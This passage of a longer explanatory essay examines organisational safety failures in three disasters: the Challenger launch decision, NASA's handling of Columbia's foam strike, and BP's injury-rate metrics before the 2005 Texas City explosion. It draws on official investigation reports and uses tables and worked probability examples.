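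Thiokol asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about thirty. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson argued against launching until they saw that nobody was listening. Jerald Mason, the most senior manager there, told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then decided to recommend a launch. Lund said later that they had tried to prove that the motor would fail but couldn't. When Thiokol came back on the line, Stanley Reinartz, Mulloy's manager, asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke.

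Mulloy phoned Aldrich at about 11:30 that night and told him that the booster recovery ships were struggling in bad weather. He didn't mention the O-rings, because he regarded them as a Level III matter that had already been settled. At five the next morning, he and Reinartz spoke to William Lucas, the director of Marshall, who was outside the chain that approved launches. They told Lucas that some people at Thiokol had at first advised against launching below 53°F, and he saw the signed recommendation to launch. Lucas told neither Aldrich nor Moore. The Rogers Commission also noted that the Mission Management Team, which made the final decisions that morning, had no safety representative.

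### Where each warning stopped

Applying the test of the last level that knew to these warnings gives a mixed picture.

| Warning | Last level that knew | What it heard |
|---|---|---|
| First erosion, 1981 | Possibly the head of NASA | A memo, with nothing in the reviews |
| Second ring unreliable, 1982–83 | Level I | A new classification with a waiver attached |
| Erosion on the tenth flight, 1984 | Deputy administrator | Some erosion possible, within the tested margin |
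| Cold makes leaks likelier, 1985 | Level III | Acceptable |
| Launch constraint and six waivers, 1985–86 | Level III | Mulloy imposed and waived it himself |
| Joint needs urgent work, August 1985 | Level I | Critical, but safe to fly |
| Engineers oppose a cold launch, January 1986 | Director of Marshall | A concern, now resolved |

The table supports the Rogers Commission's view that the officials who decided to launch were uninformed, at least about the cold, the constraint and the teleconference. The Commission thought it highly unlikely that they would have launched if they had known all the facts. Gene Thomas, the launch director, testified that he would not have launched below 53°F if he had known about Thiokol's first recommendation.

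Aldrich described several ways he had been left uninformed. Nobody told him about the teleconference. Marshall and headquarters had dealt with each other directly about the joint in the summer of 1985, and the budget for new test cases also bypassed his office. Marshall's booster project had not classed erosion as an anomaly, so he received no anomaly reports about it.

It is harder to say that Level I as a whole didn't know. The Commission found that the August briefing was detailed enough to require corrective action before the next flight. *Power to Explore*, NASA's history of Marshall, summarises the Commission's charge against managers at Marshall and Thiokol as a failure either to inform senior officials or to act promptly. The Commission could have made much the same charge against headquarters, which had been informed and did not act.

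The House Committee on Science and Technology's *Investigation of the Challenger Accident* (1986) objected mainly to the view that poor communication was the underlying problem. The committee agreed that Marshall should have passed on the concerns about temperature, and thought that Reinartz might have broken NASA's policy by not reporting the teleconference. But it said that information about the joint had gone to all levels of shuttle management, and that top people at NASA and its contractors had failed to act on it for several years. They chose to keep flying with a flawed design during a 27-month programme of improvements.

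Lucas's case is good evidence for the committee's view. He testified that he would have objected if he had known how strongly Thiokol's engineers opposed the launch. But he knew that some of them had recommended against it, and a signed page from their management reassured him. Telling more people about a warning may not help much if they are also given a reason to ignore it.

The committee overstated its case when it said that no one had suggested grounding the fleet. Robert Ebeling, a manager at Thiokol, had told colleagues on the O-ring task force that the company should not ship any more motors until it had fixed the joint. When the Commission asked whether he had voiced this concern, he answered, "Unfortunately, not to the right people." The committee also complained that NASA's communication system sent out too much information with little indication of what was important, which is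 a communication problem.

The House committee that investigated the accident blamed NASA's slow response to the fault partly on pressure to reach 24 flights a year, and accepted that Congress, including the committee itself, had contributed to it. This pressure explains why managers wanted to keep flying, but not how they convinced themselves and each other that it was safe.

### Normalization of deviance

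Diane Vaughan's explanation is that they did it by following the rules. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), she argued that the people who approved the flights were mostly not hiding the damage or knowingly gambling with it. NASA had procedures for dealing with unexpected problems, and by applying them repeatedly, engineers and managers came to treat the damage as expected. The "deviance" in her term is the difference between how the joint behaved and how its designers had predicted it would behave. In outline, the process has five steps:

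1. A part does something its designers did not predict.
2. Engineers formally record this as a risk.
3. They investigate, and find an explanation and a margin of safety.
4. Reviewers accept the risk in writing.
5. The part flies again without disaster, and the accepted damage becomes the standard for judging the next flight.

The tenth flight went through all five steps. By 1985, managers were asking whether new damage was worse than earlier damage, even though the original design allowed for no damage.

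Much in the record supports this. Boisjoly, who argued hardest against the launch, testified that until then he had been comfortable flying in normal conditions, meaning within the range of past experience. In February 1985 Thiokol called the joint's condition "not desirable but … acceptable". The House committee found that the last Flight Readiness Review had followed established procedure.

But people did not always follow the rules. Mulloy's launch constraint should have been reported to Level II, and Marshall should have tracked the first erosion. The Commission thought that Marshall's managers tended to keep serious problems within Marshall and try to solve them there. This is closer to concealment than what Vaughan describes, although both can be true. A manager who has come to see a problem as normal has no reason to report it to his superiors, and this is roughly how Mulloy explained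 not telling Aldrich.

### Was NASA learning that the risk was small?

Engineers sometimes learn that a worrying fault is harmless. The Air Force's Titan III rocket, on which Thiokol had based its design, had flown more than a thousand similar joints without a failure, even though gas routinely reached the O-rings through the putty in ground tests. George Morefield, an engineer at another booster contractor, pointed this out to Mulloy in 1984, but said he thought the shuttle's joint was more likely to fail.

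The case that NASA was learning, and not just getting used to the damage, would be stronger if its engineers understood the cause, if the damage was not becoming more common, if the engineers reconsidered when it exceeded a limit set in advance, and if there had been enough flights to settle the question.

NASA failed on the first two. The Commission found that neither NASA nor Thiokol fully understood how the joint sealed, and damage became more common as the leak-check pressure rose. On the third, the 0.171 inches of erosion was more than twice the calculated maximum. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, suggested to Mulloy that this should have cast doubt on the analysis for the joints between cases. He replied that the nozzle ring had never been able to seal and that the low-pressure check had hidden the fault. His explanation may have been true, but it meant that a result contradicting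 the analysis did not count against it.

Learning from past flights also means counting those on which nothing went wrong. On the night of the teleconference, the managers compared temperatures only for flights with damaged O-rings and saw no pattern. When the undamaged flights are included, the record shows damage on all four flights at 63°F or below and on three of twenty at 66°F or above, though statisticians have since disagreed about how much the managers could have learned from this.

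In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the Commission's report, the physicist Richard Feynman found that engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle on a given flight at roughly 1 in 100, while management put it at 1 in 100,000. He noted that, at management's figure, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

The shuttle's 24 flights without a loss were very weak evidence that it was as safe as management claimed. The chance of such a run was about 79 percent if the engineers' estimate of the risk was right, and nearly 100 percent if the managers' was. Someone who initially thought the two estimates equally likely should therefore have ended up about 56 percent confident in the managers' estimate.

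The history of other rockets was more informative. Of nearly 2,900 solid-fuel rocket flights, 121 had failed, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought a failure rate of 1 in 50 was reasonable for mature designs, and that with special care it might fall below 1 in 100. NASA answered that a vehicle carrying people must have a probability of success "very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether this meant the probability was close to 1 or ought to be.

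Richard Feynman found a similar gap for the shuttle's main engines. Engineers at Marshall estimated the chance of failure at 1 in 300, while the NASA management they reported to claimed 1 in 100,000. Management arrived at its number differently, and nothing suggests that it started with the engineers' figure and softened it. More reports from the engineers would not have changed that number unless management also had to reconcile the two figures.

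People seem to be too reassured by near misses even when they have no launch schedule to meet. Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley tested this in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008). In one experiment, participants judged a manager in charge of an unmanned spacecraft. He made the same decisions and skipped the same checks in every version, but the outcome varied. Participants who read that the craft had survived a flaw by luck rated him about as highly as those who read that nothing had gone wrong, and more highly than those who read that the craft was lost.

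In another experiment, participants chose whether to drive a Mars rover through a storm. Those who knew that earlier storms had done no harm were more willing to drive, though everyone was given the same odds of damage. The choices were hypothetical and no lives were at stake, but they suggest that even if a company records every near miss, its managers may read the reports as good news.

Mulloy told the Commission that the O-rings had a wide margin, because a ring could lose 0.125 inches and still seal, while the worst erosion in a joint between cases was 0.053 inches. Feynman objected to calling this a "safety factor". He argued that if engineers design a bridge to carry a load without cracking, and a beam cracks a third of the way through under that load, the design has failed and the bridge does not have a safety factor of three.

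He found the same drift in the main engines, where turbine blades were cracking. Under the Federal Aviation Administration's rules, a crack counts as a failure, and two sample engines must each run without one for twice the time being certified. NASA eventually allowed blades to run for 1,375 seconds at full power, even though inspectors had already found cracks at that running time. It justified this by counting only a completely broken blade as a failure, and by that definition no engine had yet failed.

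## Refused requests and the burden of proof: NASA during Columbia's last flight

NASA came to accept foam falling from the shuttle's fuel tank much as it had accepted damaged O-rings. The specification did not allow the tank to shed debris, and engineers had designed the shuttle's heat shield to withstand only very light impacts. But on the first flight, in 1981, debris damaged *Columbia*'s tiles so badly that technicians had to replace more than 300. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), foam loss is visible on 65 of the 79 flights for which NASA had pictures. Managers gradually came to see the damage as something to repair between flights.

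In October 2002, three months before *Columbia*'s last launch, foam broke off near the struts that joined the fuel tank to the shuttle and hit one of the boosters. NASA's photo analysts recommended classing this as an in-flight anomaly, which would have required NASA to resolve the problem, or show that it was harmless, before the next launch. NASA had classed every earlier known loss of foam from that spot as an anomaly. This time Ron Dittemore, the shuttle program manager, and the panel he chaired only asked the tank's engineers to find the cause. Their deadline later slipped until after *Columbia* was due back.

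### Three requests for pictures

About 82 seconds after launch on 16 January 2003, foam from the same spot hit *Columbia*'s left wing at roughly 500 miles per hour. Photo analysts saw the strike on film the next morning, but no camera had a clear view of the point of impact. The location mattered because tiles covered the underside of the wing, while panels of reinforced carbon-carbon formed its front edge.

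Bob Page, who led the analysts, asked Wayne Hale, a shuttle manager at the Kennedy Space Center, to try to get pictures of the wing in orbit. Hale, who had a Top Secret clearance and knew how NASA requested pictures from the military, agreed to look into it. That afternoon he phoned Dittemore and Linda Ham, who chaired the Mission Management Team, to tell them about the strike.

Engineers from NASA, Boeing and United Space Alliance, the contractor that ran most shuttle operations, formed a Debris Assessment Team to work out how bad the damage might be. Rodney Rocha of NASA and Pam Madera of United Space Alliance led it. Under NASA's procedures, the team should have become a "Tiger Team", with a defined role and shuttle managers in charge of it, but it never did. Its only guidance was a deadline of 24 January.

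By 21 January the team's members wanted pictures too. Bob White, a manager at United Space Alliance with employees on the team, phoned Lambert Austin, head of the shuttle's systems integration office, on their behalf. Austin then asked a military support office what it would take to get pictures, though he described this as gathering information. Rocha emailed Paul Shack, a manager in NASA's engineering directorate, and asked, "Can we petition (beg) for outside agency assistance?"

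On the morning of 22 January, Hale asked a military representative at Kennedy to start planning, and U.S. Strategic Command began identifying equipment that could take the pictures. Austin phoned Ham to tell her. At 8:30 a NASA liaison officer cancelled the request, telling the military that the agency had found its own resources. NASA made and withdrew the request within 90 minutes, ending both Page's attempt and White's.

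Rocha's request ended later that morning with an email from Shack, which said that Ralph Roe, the head of the shuttle's vehicle engineering office, had told the program that his office was not asking for outside pictures. The Debris Assessment Team took this as a final answer to its own request. But the refusal was partly a response to the effort Hale had started at Kennedy, and nobody had raised Rocha's request at a meeting of Ham's team.

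### What Ham knew

NASA's *Press Roundtable STS-107 Mission Management* (2003) is the transcript of a meeting that July at which Ham gave reporters her account. She said that on 22 January Austin had told her about a possible request from United Space Alliance for pictures, but did not know who there wanted them. She asked the company, the vehicle engineering office and the Mission Evaluation Room, which provided engineering support during flights. They told her they knew of no request, so she told Hale there was no need to pursue it.

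She said she learned several weeks after the accident that Rocha and Madera had wanted the pictures. Both had been following her team's meetings, Rocha by telephone link, and neither had brought it up. She also said she had not been reluctant to ask for outside help.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board agreed with much of this. But according to its reconstruction of that morning, Austin told her about his conversation with White, whose employees were on the Debris Assessment Team. She then asked several managers whether they had a "requirement" for pictures, but never asked the team itself.

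The Board also obtained notes in which someone recorded her giving another reason, that "even if we saw something, we couldn't do anything about it". This matches her remark in a meeting on 21 January that there was not much NASA could do about the damage during the flight. She told reporters she had been thinking out loud and couldn't recall saying it until she checked the transcript and tapes.

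News of the strike therefore reached the top within a day. News that some of the engineers analysing it wanted pictures got at least as far as Hale and Austin. Ham, the next person up, knew that somebody might want pictures, and she would have learned who and why if she had called Rocha or Madera.

### Eight missed opportunities

Besides the three requests, the Board counted eight occasions when someone might have found out more about the damage. Such chances can look more obvious after an accident than they were at the time.

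| Date | Opportunity | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 19 January | Rocha asked a manager whether the crew would inspect the wing | No reply |
| 21 January | Astronaut David Brown had probably filmed more of the tank than the 35 seconds he sent down | Nobody asked him for the rest |
| 21 January | Officials from NASA headquarters and a federal imagery agency discussed pictures at a meeting on another subject | No action |
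| 22 January | Hale asked the military to start planning | NASA cancelled the request |
| 22 January | A headquarters safety manager raised pictures with the shuttle's safety staff | They had heard that the strike was within past experience |
| 22 January | The same manager raised them with NASA's top safety official | He deferred to shuttle managers |
| 23 January | Barbara Conte, of mission operations, offered to pursue pictures for Rocha | He declined, expecting managers to refuse |
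| 29 January | William Readdy, the associate administrator for space flight, discussed a military offer of pictures | He accepted it at low priority, and nobody took any |

Ham stopped only Hale's attempt. Most of the others lapsed because someone did not reply, did not follow up, or left the matter to the shuttle's managers.

### Proving that the flight was unsafe

A manager at United Space Alliance had told Madera that NASA would seek pictures only if there was a "mandatory need." When investigators asked the team's members what this meant, most shrugged. They couldn't show that pictures were mandatory without a reliable estimate of the damage, which required knowing where the foam had hit. The Board said this reversed the usual requirement to prove that a situation is safe. Robert Lund had faced a similar demand at Thiokol on the night before *Challenger*'s launch, when he tried but could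 not prove that the motor would fail.

Proof of danger is too high a standard for a check that causes little disruption. Suppose, with invented figures, that the chance of fatal damage was 1 in 50, that pictures of the shuttle had an even chance of revealing it, and that a rescue had a 1 in 4 chance of working. Taking the pictures would have interrupted some experiments, but it would have had a 1 in 400 chance of saving seven people. Nobody could have proved that the flight was unsafe, because it was 98 percent likely to be fine, but most people would still want the pictures.

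Ham and Calvin Schomburg, a tile expert whom managers often consulted, both seem to have believed that a rescue was impossible. If they were right, the pictures could not have helped the crew, and refusing them made sense. The refusal therefore depended on an assumption that nobody tested during the flight. Managers also doubted that the pictures would be good enough, but the Board found no evidence that anyone at NASA or its contractors had tried to find out how good they would be or what they would cost.

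The official route for such a request ran from the Mission Evaluation Room through Ham's team to a flight dynamics officer, who would contact the military. None of the three requests followed it. Rocha went through the engineering directorate, partly because shuttle managers were not taking part in his team's work. The managers came to see his request as something engineers wanted rather than an operational need. The informal calls were faster, and only they got the military to act, but they left no official request for Ham to find when she looked for one.

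### A settled phrase

NASA distinguished between an "accepted risk", a real danger it had decided to tolerate, and "no safety-of-flight issue", which meant no threat to the crew or the vehicle. In practice people blurred the two. After a loss of foam in 1992, one office closed the matter as an accepted risk and another as no safety-of-flight issue. At the flight review after the October 2002 foam strike, senior officials objected to the claim that foam had never been a safety-of-flight issue, but managers still accepted the case for flying. If they had called foam a danger in January, they would have contradicted a review that many of them had attended.

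Ham herself had little faith in that review. She emailed Dittemore on 21 January that its rationale "was lousy then and still is". The Board thought her main worry was the next flight, because NASA would have to delay both that flight and space station work if the rationale failed. On 22 January she asked Austin and Roe whether they could say that foam was too light to do dangerous damage. Austin's reply began "NO", and he named the carbon-carbon panels among the most critical areas.

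On 17 January, before any analysis, managers decided that the strike posed no safety issue and that work on it could wait until after the holiday weekend, though Boeing's engineers worked through the weekend anyway. On 23 January a flight director told the crew about the strike in case a reporter asked, and said there was "absolutely no concern for entry". On 24 January Ham's team learned of this assurance before it heard the Debris Assessment Team's results. On 29 January Readdy gave the military's offer a low priority because Ham's team had concluded that there was no safety-of-flight issue.

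### The slide

The Debris Assessment Team's results came mostly from Crater, a formula for predicting how deep debris will cut into a tile. Engineers had calibrated it on pieces of up to 3 cubic inches, about the size of a golf ball. Within that range, it usually predicted deeper damage than tests produced. For *Columbia*, it predicted a hole deeper than the tile was thick. The team discounted this result because Crater usually overestimated damage and ignored the denser layer at the bottom of each tile.

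How far the foam lay outside the tested range depends on the measure. In Crater's equation, the depth of the hole rises in proportion to the diameter of the debris if its shape stays the same. The formula was valid for diameters up to 2 inches, and the team entered 6, only three times that limit. By volume, however, the foam was 640 times larger than the test pieces by the team's estimate, or 400 times by the Board's. The formula's record of overestimating the damage from a golf ball does not show that it will overestimate the damage from foam that Boeing's analysts described as the size of a large cooler.

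At 7 a.m. on 24 January the team briefed Don McCormack, the chief manager of the Mission Evaluation Room, with so many engineers present that some lined the hallway. One slide, on how far to trust Crater, was titled "Review of Test Data Indicates Conservatism for Tile Penetration". Its first lines were also reassuring: Crater had significantly overestimated damage in tests, and foam needed a lot of energy to break a tile's hard coating. Further down, the slide stated that foam could break the coating if it was heavy and fast enough, and could then do significant damage.

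The line "Flight condition is significantly outside of test database" appeared only at the bottom of the slide, and an indented line beneath it gave the volume of the foam as 1,920 cubic inches, compared with 3 in the tests. Someone who read only the title would have thought the tests supported the team's conclusion, when no test had come close to this strike. The Board's report included a critique of the slide by Edward Tufte, an expert on presenting data. He noted that the slide used "significant" or "significantly" five times, with meanings that ranged from a measurable difference in a test to damage that could kill the crew.

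The engineers also stressed these uncertainties aloud. An hour later McCormack summarised their work for Ham's team without the slides. According to the transcript, which Spaceflight Now reprinted with the Board's account of the flight, he called Crater "their official evaluation tool". He reported possible significant damage to the tiles but no burn-through, and he mentioned a lot of uncertainty about the size of the debris, where it had hit and at what angle. He didn't mention that Crater was being used far outside its tested range, so his listeners had no reason to doubt the tool itself.

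He also said that he saw no issue if the foam had hit the carbon-carbon. The evidence for this was weaker than his statement suggested. A similar formula, based on tests with ice, predicted that debris would break through the panels at angles above 15 degrees, and in one of the team's scenarios the foam hit them at 21 degrees. The team judged that foam would not break through because it was less dense than ice, but some of the engineers were uncomfortable with that judgment. The damage that destroyed *Columbia* began at the front edge of the wing.

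Ham repeated McCormack's conclusion as "no safety of flight, no issue for this mission". She told reporters she had restated his points so that everyone in the room could follow. The official minutes, which she signed, did not mention the strike.

### Why nobody spoke up

Nobody at the meeting asked a technical question. Ham later cited this as a sign that everyone was comfortable with what they had heard. The Board thought the lack of open discussion about assumptions and uncertainties was itself a warning that should have led managers to probe further. In its view, managers did not hear the engineers' concerns partly because they did not ask or listen.

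After the accident, program managers said engineers with a safety concern had a duty to raise it. The Board replied that leaders had a duty, perhaps a greater one, to create ways for engineers to do so. Members of the Debris Assessment Team told investigators they had feared ridicule from colleagues and managers. Rocha, who never sent his angriest email, said he had not wanted to jump the chain of command.

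Some engineers also shared their own results selectively. Bob Daugherty, at NASA's Langley centre, simulated landings with two flat tyres in case the strike had damaged the landing gear door. He shared the worst scenario only with his managers and a few engineers at the Johnson Space Center, but sent his favourable results to a wider group that included Rocha.

Phil Engelauf, who represented mission operations on Ham's team, accepted that communication had broken down. But when a reporter asked how the system had failed, he said that NASA had noticed the foam, analysed it and "got the wrong answer". He had a point about the analysis. By 27 January Rocha had become more comfortable with it, and he and several other engineers told a manager that they agreed there was no safety-of-flight issue. Ham had heard their conclusion correctly, but not how weak its basis was or that most of them still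 wanted the pictures that could have tested it.

### What pictures could have changed

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board claimed only that the missed opportunities might have led NASA to discover the damage. At the Board's request, NASA later worked out what it could have done if it had known about the damage early enough. Two astronauts could have gone on a spacewalk and tried to plug the hole with metal from the cabin and bags of water that would freeze in place, but NASA rated this repair as high risk.

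A rescue looked more promising. Technicians were already preparing the shuttle *Atlantis* for its next flight, and by working around the clock they might have had it ready to launch by about 10 February. *Columbia*'s crew could have made their supplies last until about 15 February, which left little room for delay. *Atlantis* would also have flown with the same unsolved foam problem.

The plan also required NASA to be certain of the damage by about the seventh day of the flight, partly because the crew would have had to start saving supplies early. The seventh day was 22 January, when NASA cancelled the request. Pictures from Page's request on 17 January might have come in time, but pictures from Conte's offer on 23 January or the military's offer on 29 January would probably have come too late for this rescue.

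Engelauf said no one could know whether a rescue would have worked, because the study assumed circumstances that did not exist during the flight. But he and Ham both told reporters that NASA would certainly have attempted one. That is hard to reconcile with the view that pictures were not worth taking because nobody could have acted on them.

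## Measuring the wrong thing: BP before Texas City

Nobody had a picture of the damaged wing during *Columbia*'s last flight, but BP had plenty of evidence about the state of its refinery in Texas City. For three years before the explosion of 23 March 2005, auditors, consultants and the refinery's own managers described its condition in writing, and several of their reports reached senior executives. But those executives also saw the refinery's injury rate improving and took this as a sign that the refinery was becoming safer.

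### The tower

On the morning of the explosion, operators were restarting a unit that made ingredients for petrol after a month of maintenance. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), they pumped flammable liquid into a 170-foot tower for more than three hours without letting any out. At 1:04 p.m. the liquid was 158 feet deep, but the control system showed 7.9 feet. Sixteen minutes later, liquid that had escaped through the tower's relief valves and out of an open vent stack exploded. The blast killed 15 contractors in or near temporary trailers, which BP had placed as close as 121 feet from the drum below the stack, and injured 180 others.

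Similar accidents had nearly happened many times. In more than three-quarters of the startups over the previous five years, the liquid had risen above the range of the tower's gauge. Operators did not report this, and managers did not check the computer records that showed it. Flammable material had also escaped from the same stack eight times before. Staff recorded five of these releases as environmental releases and did not enter the other three in any BP database. The refinery investigated only two of the eight as safety incidents. So some of the evidence was already missing when staff wrote reports for London.

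### Two kinds of safety

Personal safety and process safety depend on different work. Harnesses, training and supervision prevent falls, which mostly hurt one worker at a time. Preventing an explosion depends on inspecting pipes, testing alarms and designing vents that can handle an overflow. In 2004, staff at Texas City filed 48,000 observations of how people were working, under a programme that did not usually cover process safety.

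After three serious incidents at BP's Grangemouth refinery in Scotland in 2000, three of the company's senior process safety engineers, including the process safety manager at Texas City, wrote an article about the lessons. They explained in the article, published in 2004, that figures such as days away from work were not a good indication of process safety. The CSB found that a number of BP's managers, including executives, knew little about the lessons from Grangemouth.

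### How safety figures reached London

BP's policy required the head of each refinery to send a yearly safety report to the group chief executive. In practice, the staff of the group vice-president for refining received the reports and merged them. Managers in the refining and marketing division then compiled another report for the chief executive, and the vice-president's staff prepared one for the board committee that monitored safety.

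The policy required figures for deaths, injuries, illnesses, days away from work, and some spills and chemical releases, but no explicit measures of process safety. The division's report to the chief executive for 2004 claimed "real advancements" in safety but did not mention the three major accidents at Texas City that year, which had killed three people. Because the policy required figures for deaths, the omission was filtering as well as poor measurement.

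The refinery's bonus scheme, which executives in London approved, focused attention on the same figures. Costs counted for 50 percent and safety for 10 percent, and in 2003 and 2004 the only safety measure was the injury rate.

### What an injury rate can show

The standard American injury rate is the number of recordable injuries and illnesses per 100 full-time workers per year. A company multiplies its number of cases by 200,000, the hours 100 full-time employees work in a year, and divides by the hours its own staff worked. The official rate leaves out deaths. BP included them but counted a death the same as any other injury.

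Suppose a refinery has 1,800 employees who each work 2,000 hours a year, or 3.6 million hours in all. The table uses BP's method.

| Invented year | Injuries and deaths | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary year | 27 | 1.5 |
| Better year | 18 | 1.0 |
| Better year, but with three deaths as well | 21 | 1.2 |
| Better year, but with an explosion as bad as Texas City's | 213 | 11.8 |

The refinery could have three deaths and still report that its injury rate had fallen by more than a fifth. An explosion raises that rate enormously, but corroded pipes and broken alarms do not affect it before the explosion happens.

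Averaging over many years would not help much either. A 1-in-50 yearly chance of an explosion that kills or injures 195 people would add about 0.2 to the long-run average rate, which is about as much as the rate would typically change by chance from one year to the next with around 18 injuries a year.

The injury rate also depends on people reporting their injuries. Texas City's safety plan for 2005 listed as a key risk that the site was not reporting all incidents "in fear of consequences", so the rate may have been unreliable even as a measure of personal safety.

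Like BP, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal regulator, relied on injury rates, and it concentrated its inspections on workplaces where they were high. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2007) said in a statement released with its report that OSHA had carried out only one planned process safety inspection at Texas City in the twenty years before the explosion. Even an inspector independent of a refinery's managers is likely to miss the same danger as they do if both rely on the same figure.

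### Who knew

In 2002 a new director took charge of BP's sites around Houston and thought the equipment at the Texas City refinery was "in complete decline". After consulting headquarters in London, he ordered a study. It found more than 80 hydrocarbon releases in two years and raised "serious concerns about the potential for a major site incident". It also rated the refinery's personal safety as excellent.

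Executives in London received the study, and the group vice-president for refining asked how the site had got into such a poor state. A second study, that October, attributed its condition to a decade of maintenance cuts. BP had merged with Amoco, the refinery's previous owner, in 1999 and then told its businesses to cut cash costs by 25 percent. The head of one BP refinery thought this unsafe and refused to make the full cut, but Texas City came close to the target. Eleven days before the second study appeared, the vice-president had warned his refineries that refining was in "crisis mode" financially.

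In September 2003 BP's safety auditors found the refinery's infrastructure and equipment in poor condition. The following March, internal auditors in London summarised 35 such audits from across the company and reported that business units did not understand or address major hazards. The head of refining and marketing responded by telling his units to check that people were following BP's "Golden Rules", which dealt mainly with personal safety risks such as working at heights.

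That same month a furnace pipe burst at Texas City and caused a fire that cost $30 million. In 2003 an inspector had recommended checking the pipework, but nobody did. A contractor fell to his death in May. In July the head of refining and marketing visited, and the site reported its "best ever" injury rate. In September, hot water and steam killed two more workers. In October the head of refining and marketing and other senior executives discussed the deaths with the refinery's manager. They saw photographs of the victims, but the presentation gave a casual attitude to rules as the main cause.

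Late in 2004, consultants from the Telos Group surveyed 1,080 of the refinery's employees and interviewed 112. They found "an exceptional degree of fear of catastrophic incidents", and some workers thought managers were "too worried about seat belts". In February 2005, managers from the refinery told the group vice-president for refining about the main findings, the deaths and the cuts to that year's budget. Executives had asked for a further 25 percent cut, and the head of the refinery had persuaded them to restore less than half of it.

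The refinery's safety plan, dated 15 March 2005, warned that the site would probably "kill someone in the next 12-18 months". Two days later the head of the refinery told supervisors that safety performance so far that year "may be the best ever", and on 23 March the tower overflowed.

| Warning | Last level that knew | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Danger of a major incident, 2002 | Executives in London | Another study, then repairs mostly to docks, tanks and utilities |
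| Poor equipment and weak control of hazards, 2003–04 | Head of refining and marketing, at least in summary | A drive to make people follow rules |
| Three deaths, 2004 | Head of refining and marketing and other senior executives | More of the same |
| Telos survey, early 2005 | Group vice-president for refining | Praise for the refinery's efforts |
| Plan warning of a death, March 2005 | The refinery | None before the explosion |

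The table may place some warnings too low in BP's hierarchy. The CSB stated that at least one member of BP's executive board, whom it did not name, received the audits and studies.

BP's vice-president for health and safety in refining said that executives had considered intervening further at Texas City but did not, because injury rates had improved. The refinery's spending was another reason to hesitate. Solomon Associates, a firm that compares refineries, had found that Texas City spent more on maintenance than similar plants, and the refinery had raised that spending by a third in 2003 and 2004. An executive in London could have seen an expensive refinery with a good safety record that was asking for more money. But much of the extra money paid for unplanned shutdowns and breakdowns, and Solomon also ranked Texas City 79th of 82 American refineries for the share of time its equipment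 was available to run. Those figures should have made someone ask why so much spending was achieving so little.

### Misreading the figures or failing to respond

James Baker, a former Secretary of State, led the review panel that BP set up after the explosion. Its report said that BP had "mistakenly interpreted" its injury rates, which makes the failure sound like an honest error. Carolyn Merritt used harsher words in a speech that Claims Journal reported: "either did not get, or failed to respond to".

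The panel's instructions not to assign blame or look for the causes of the explosion explain some of this difference. Its findings on oversight were close to Merritt's. According to a Department of Energy safety advisory (2007), the panel found that data from individual refineries was merged and lost as reports moved up the company, and that executives either did not receive the information or did not respond to it effectively.

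The two bodies differed more over money. The panel did not find enough information to decide whether BP had ever deliberately withheld resources from safety to save money. The CSB concluded that cost-cutting and production pressure from group executives had damaged process safety. Both could be right, because the CSB's lead investigator said that executives had cut spending without assessing the effect on safety.

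Merritt's "either … or" probably describes different people. Senior refining executives were warned but did too little, which is the sixth situation. They had the 2002 study, but used the injury rate to help justify waiting. The outside directors may have been uninformed, since the safety reports to the board did not mention the 2004 accidents and no director was responsible for checking.

According to CBS News' *Independent Report Criticizes BP's Safety*, the company's own report of December 2005 placed blame no higher than the refinery's managers, whom it faulted for tolerating risks and communicating poorly. It found no evidence that anyone had knowingly put others at risk. These findings don't explain what executives in London did with the 2002 study. BP cooperated with the CSB and promised to invest about $1 billion in the site over five years. It also set up a board to oversee its American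 operations and a system for keeping the main board better informed about refinery safety.

### Ten quiet years

Directors may also be reassured when a site has had no disasters, but Texas City gave them little reason for that. In the 30 years before the explosion, 23 workers had died there.

Suppose one plant has a 1-in-50 chance of a disaster each year and another has a 1-in-25 chance. The first has an 82 percent chance (0.98 to the tenth power) of going ten years without a disaster. The second is twice as dangerous but still has a 66 percent chance.

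A director who started out thinking a plant was equally likely to be either kind would, after ten quiet years, be only 55 percent sure that it was the safer one. Reaching 95 percent would take about 143 quiet years, and the plant would have to stay the same throughout.

Small failures provide more evidence because they happen more often. Between 2002 and 2004, the yearly number of incidents at Texas City in which material escaped from pipes or vessels rose from 399 to 607. If such leaks were independent, chance alone would rarely produce a difference of more than about 60. BP recorded this figure but did not use it to manage the refinery. Better reporting could explain part of the rise, and the number of leaks can't be converted directly into the probability of an explosion. Even so, the increase over two years was better evidence of whether the refinery was getting worse than a century without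 a disaster could have been.

### Leading and lagging indicators

A lagging indicator counts failures that have already happened, such as leaks and near misses. A leading indicator measures whether safeguards are in working order, such as the share of inspections completed on time. BP relied on the injury rate, a lagging indicator that tracks personal safety rather than the risk of a major process accident.

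The process safety staff at Texas City tracked leading indicators, including equipment inspections, relief valve tests, and the share of safety action items that managers had closed. By the time of the explosion, none of these counted toward bonuses. The share of action items closed had counted until 2003. It fell from 95 percent in 2002 to 79 percent in 2004, against a target of 90 percent, and the process safety manager linked the fall to the change in the bonus formula.

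Putting the measure back into the bonus would probably have raised the figure again, but perhaps only on paper. The CSB found that staff had ticked off critical startup steps that nobody had completed, and that the maintenance system let people close a work order without making the repair, so the 95 percent may also have been too high.

After the explosion, the U.S. Chemical Safety Board recommended common standards for measuring process safety. According to the board's *The 20th Anniversary of the 2005 Fatal BP America Refinery Explosion* (2025), an industry body published a guide in 2007, and the American Petroleum Institute issued a standard, Recommended Practice 754, in 2010. The standard's current edition, from 2021, gives extra weight to more severe events.

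The standard has four tiers. Tiers 1 and 2 count releases of hazardous material, with the more serious ones in Tier 1, and companies can report them publicly. Tier 3 covers events that tested a safety system, such as a relief valve opening, and Tier 4 covers routine work such as inspections and training. Companies use Tiers 3 and 4 internally. Serious releases are hard to hide and easy to compare between companies, but a well-run plant may have almost none for years. Inspections provide figures every month, though a manager can improve them by altering the records.

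### What a board can use

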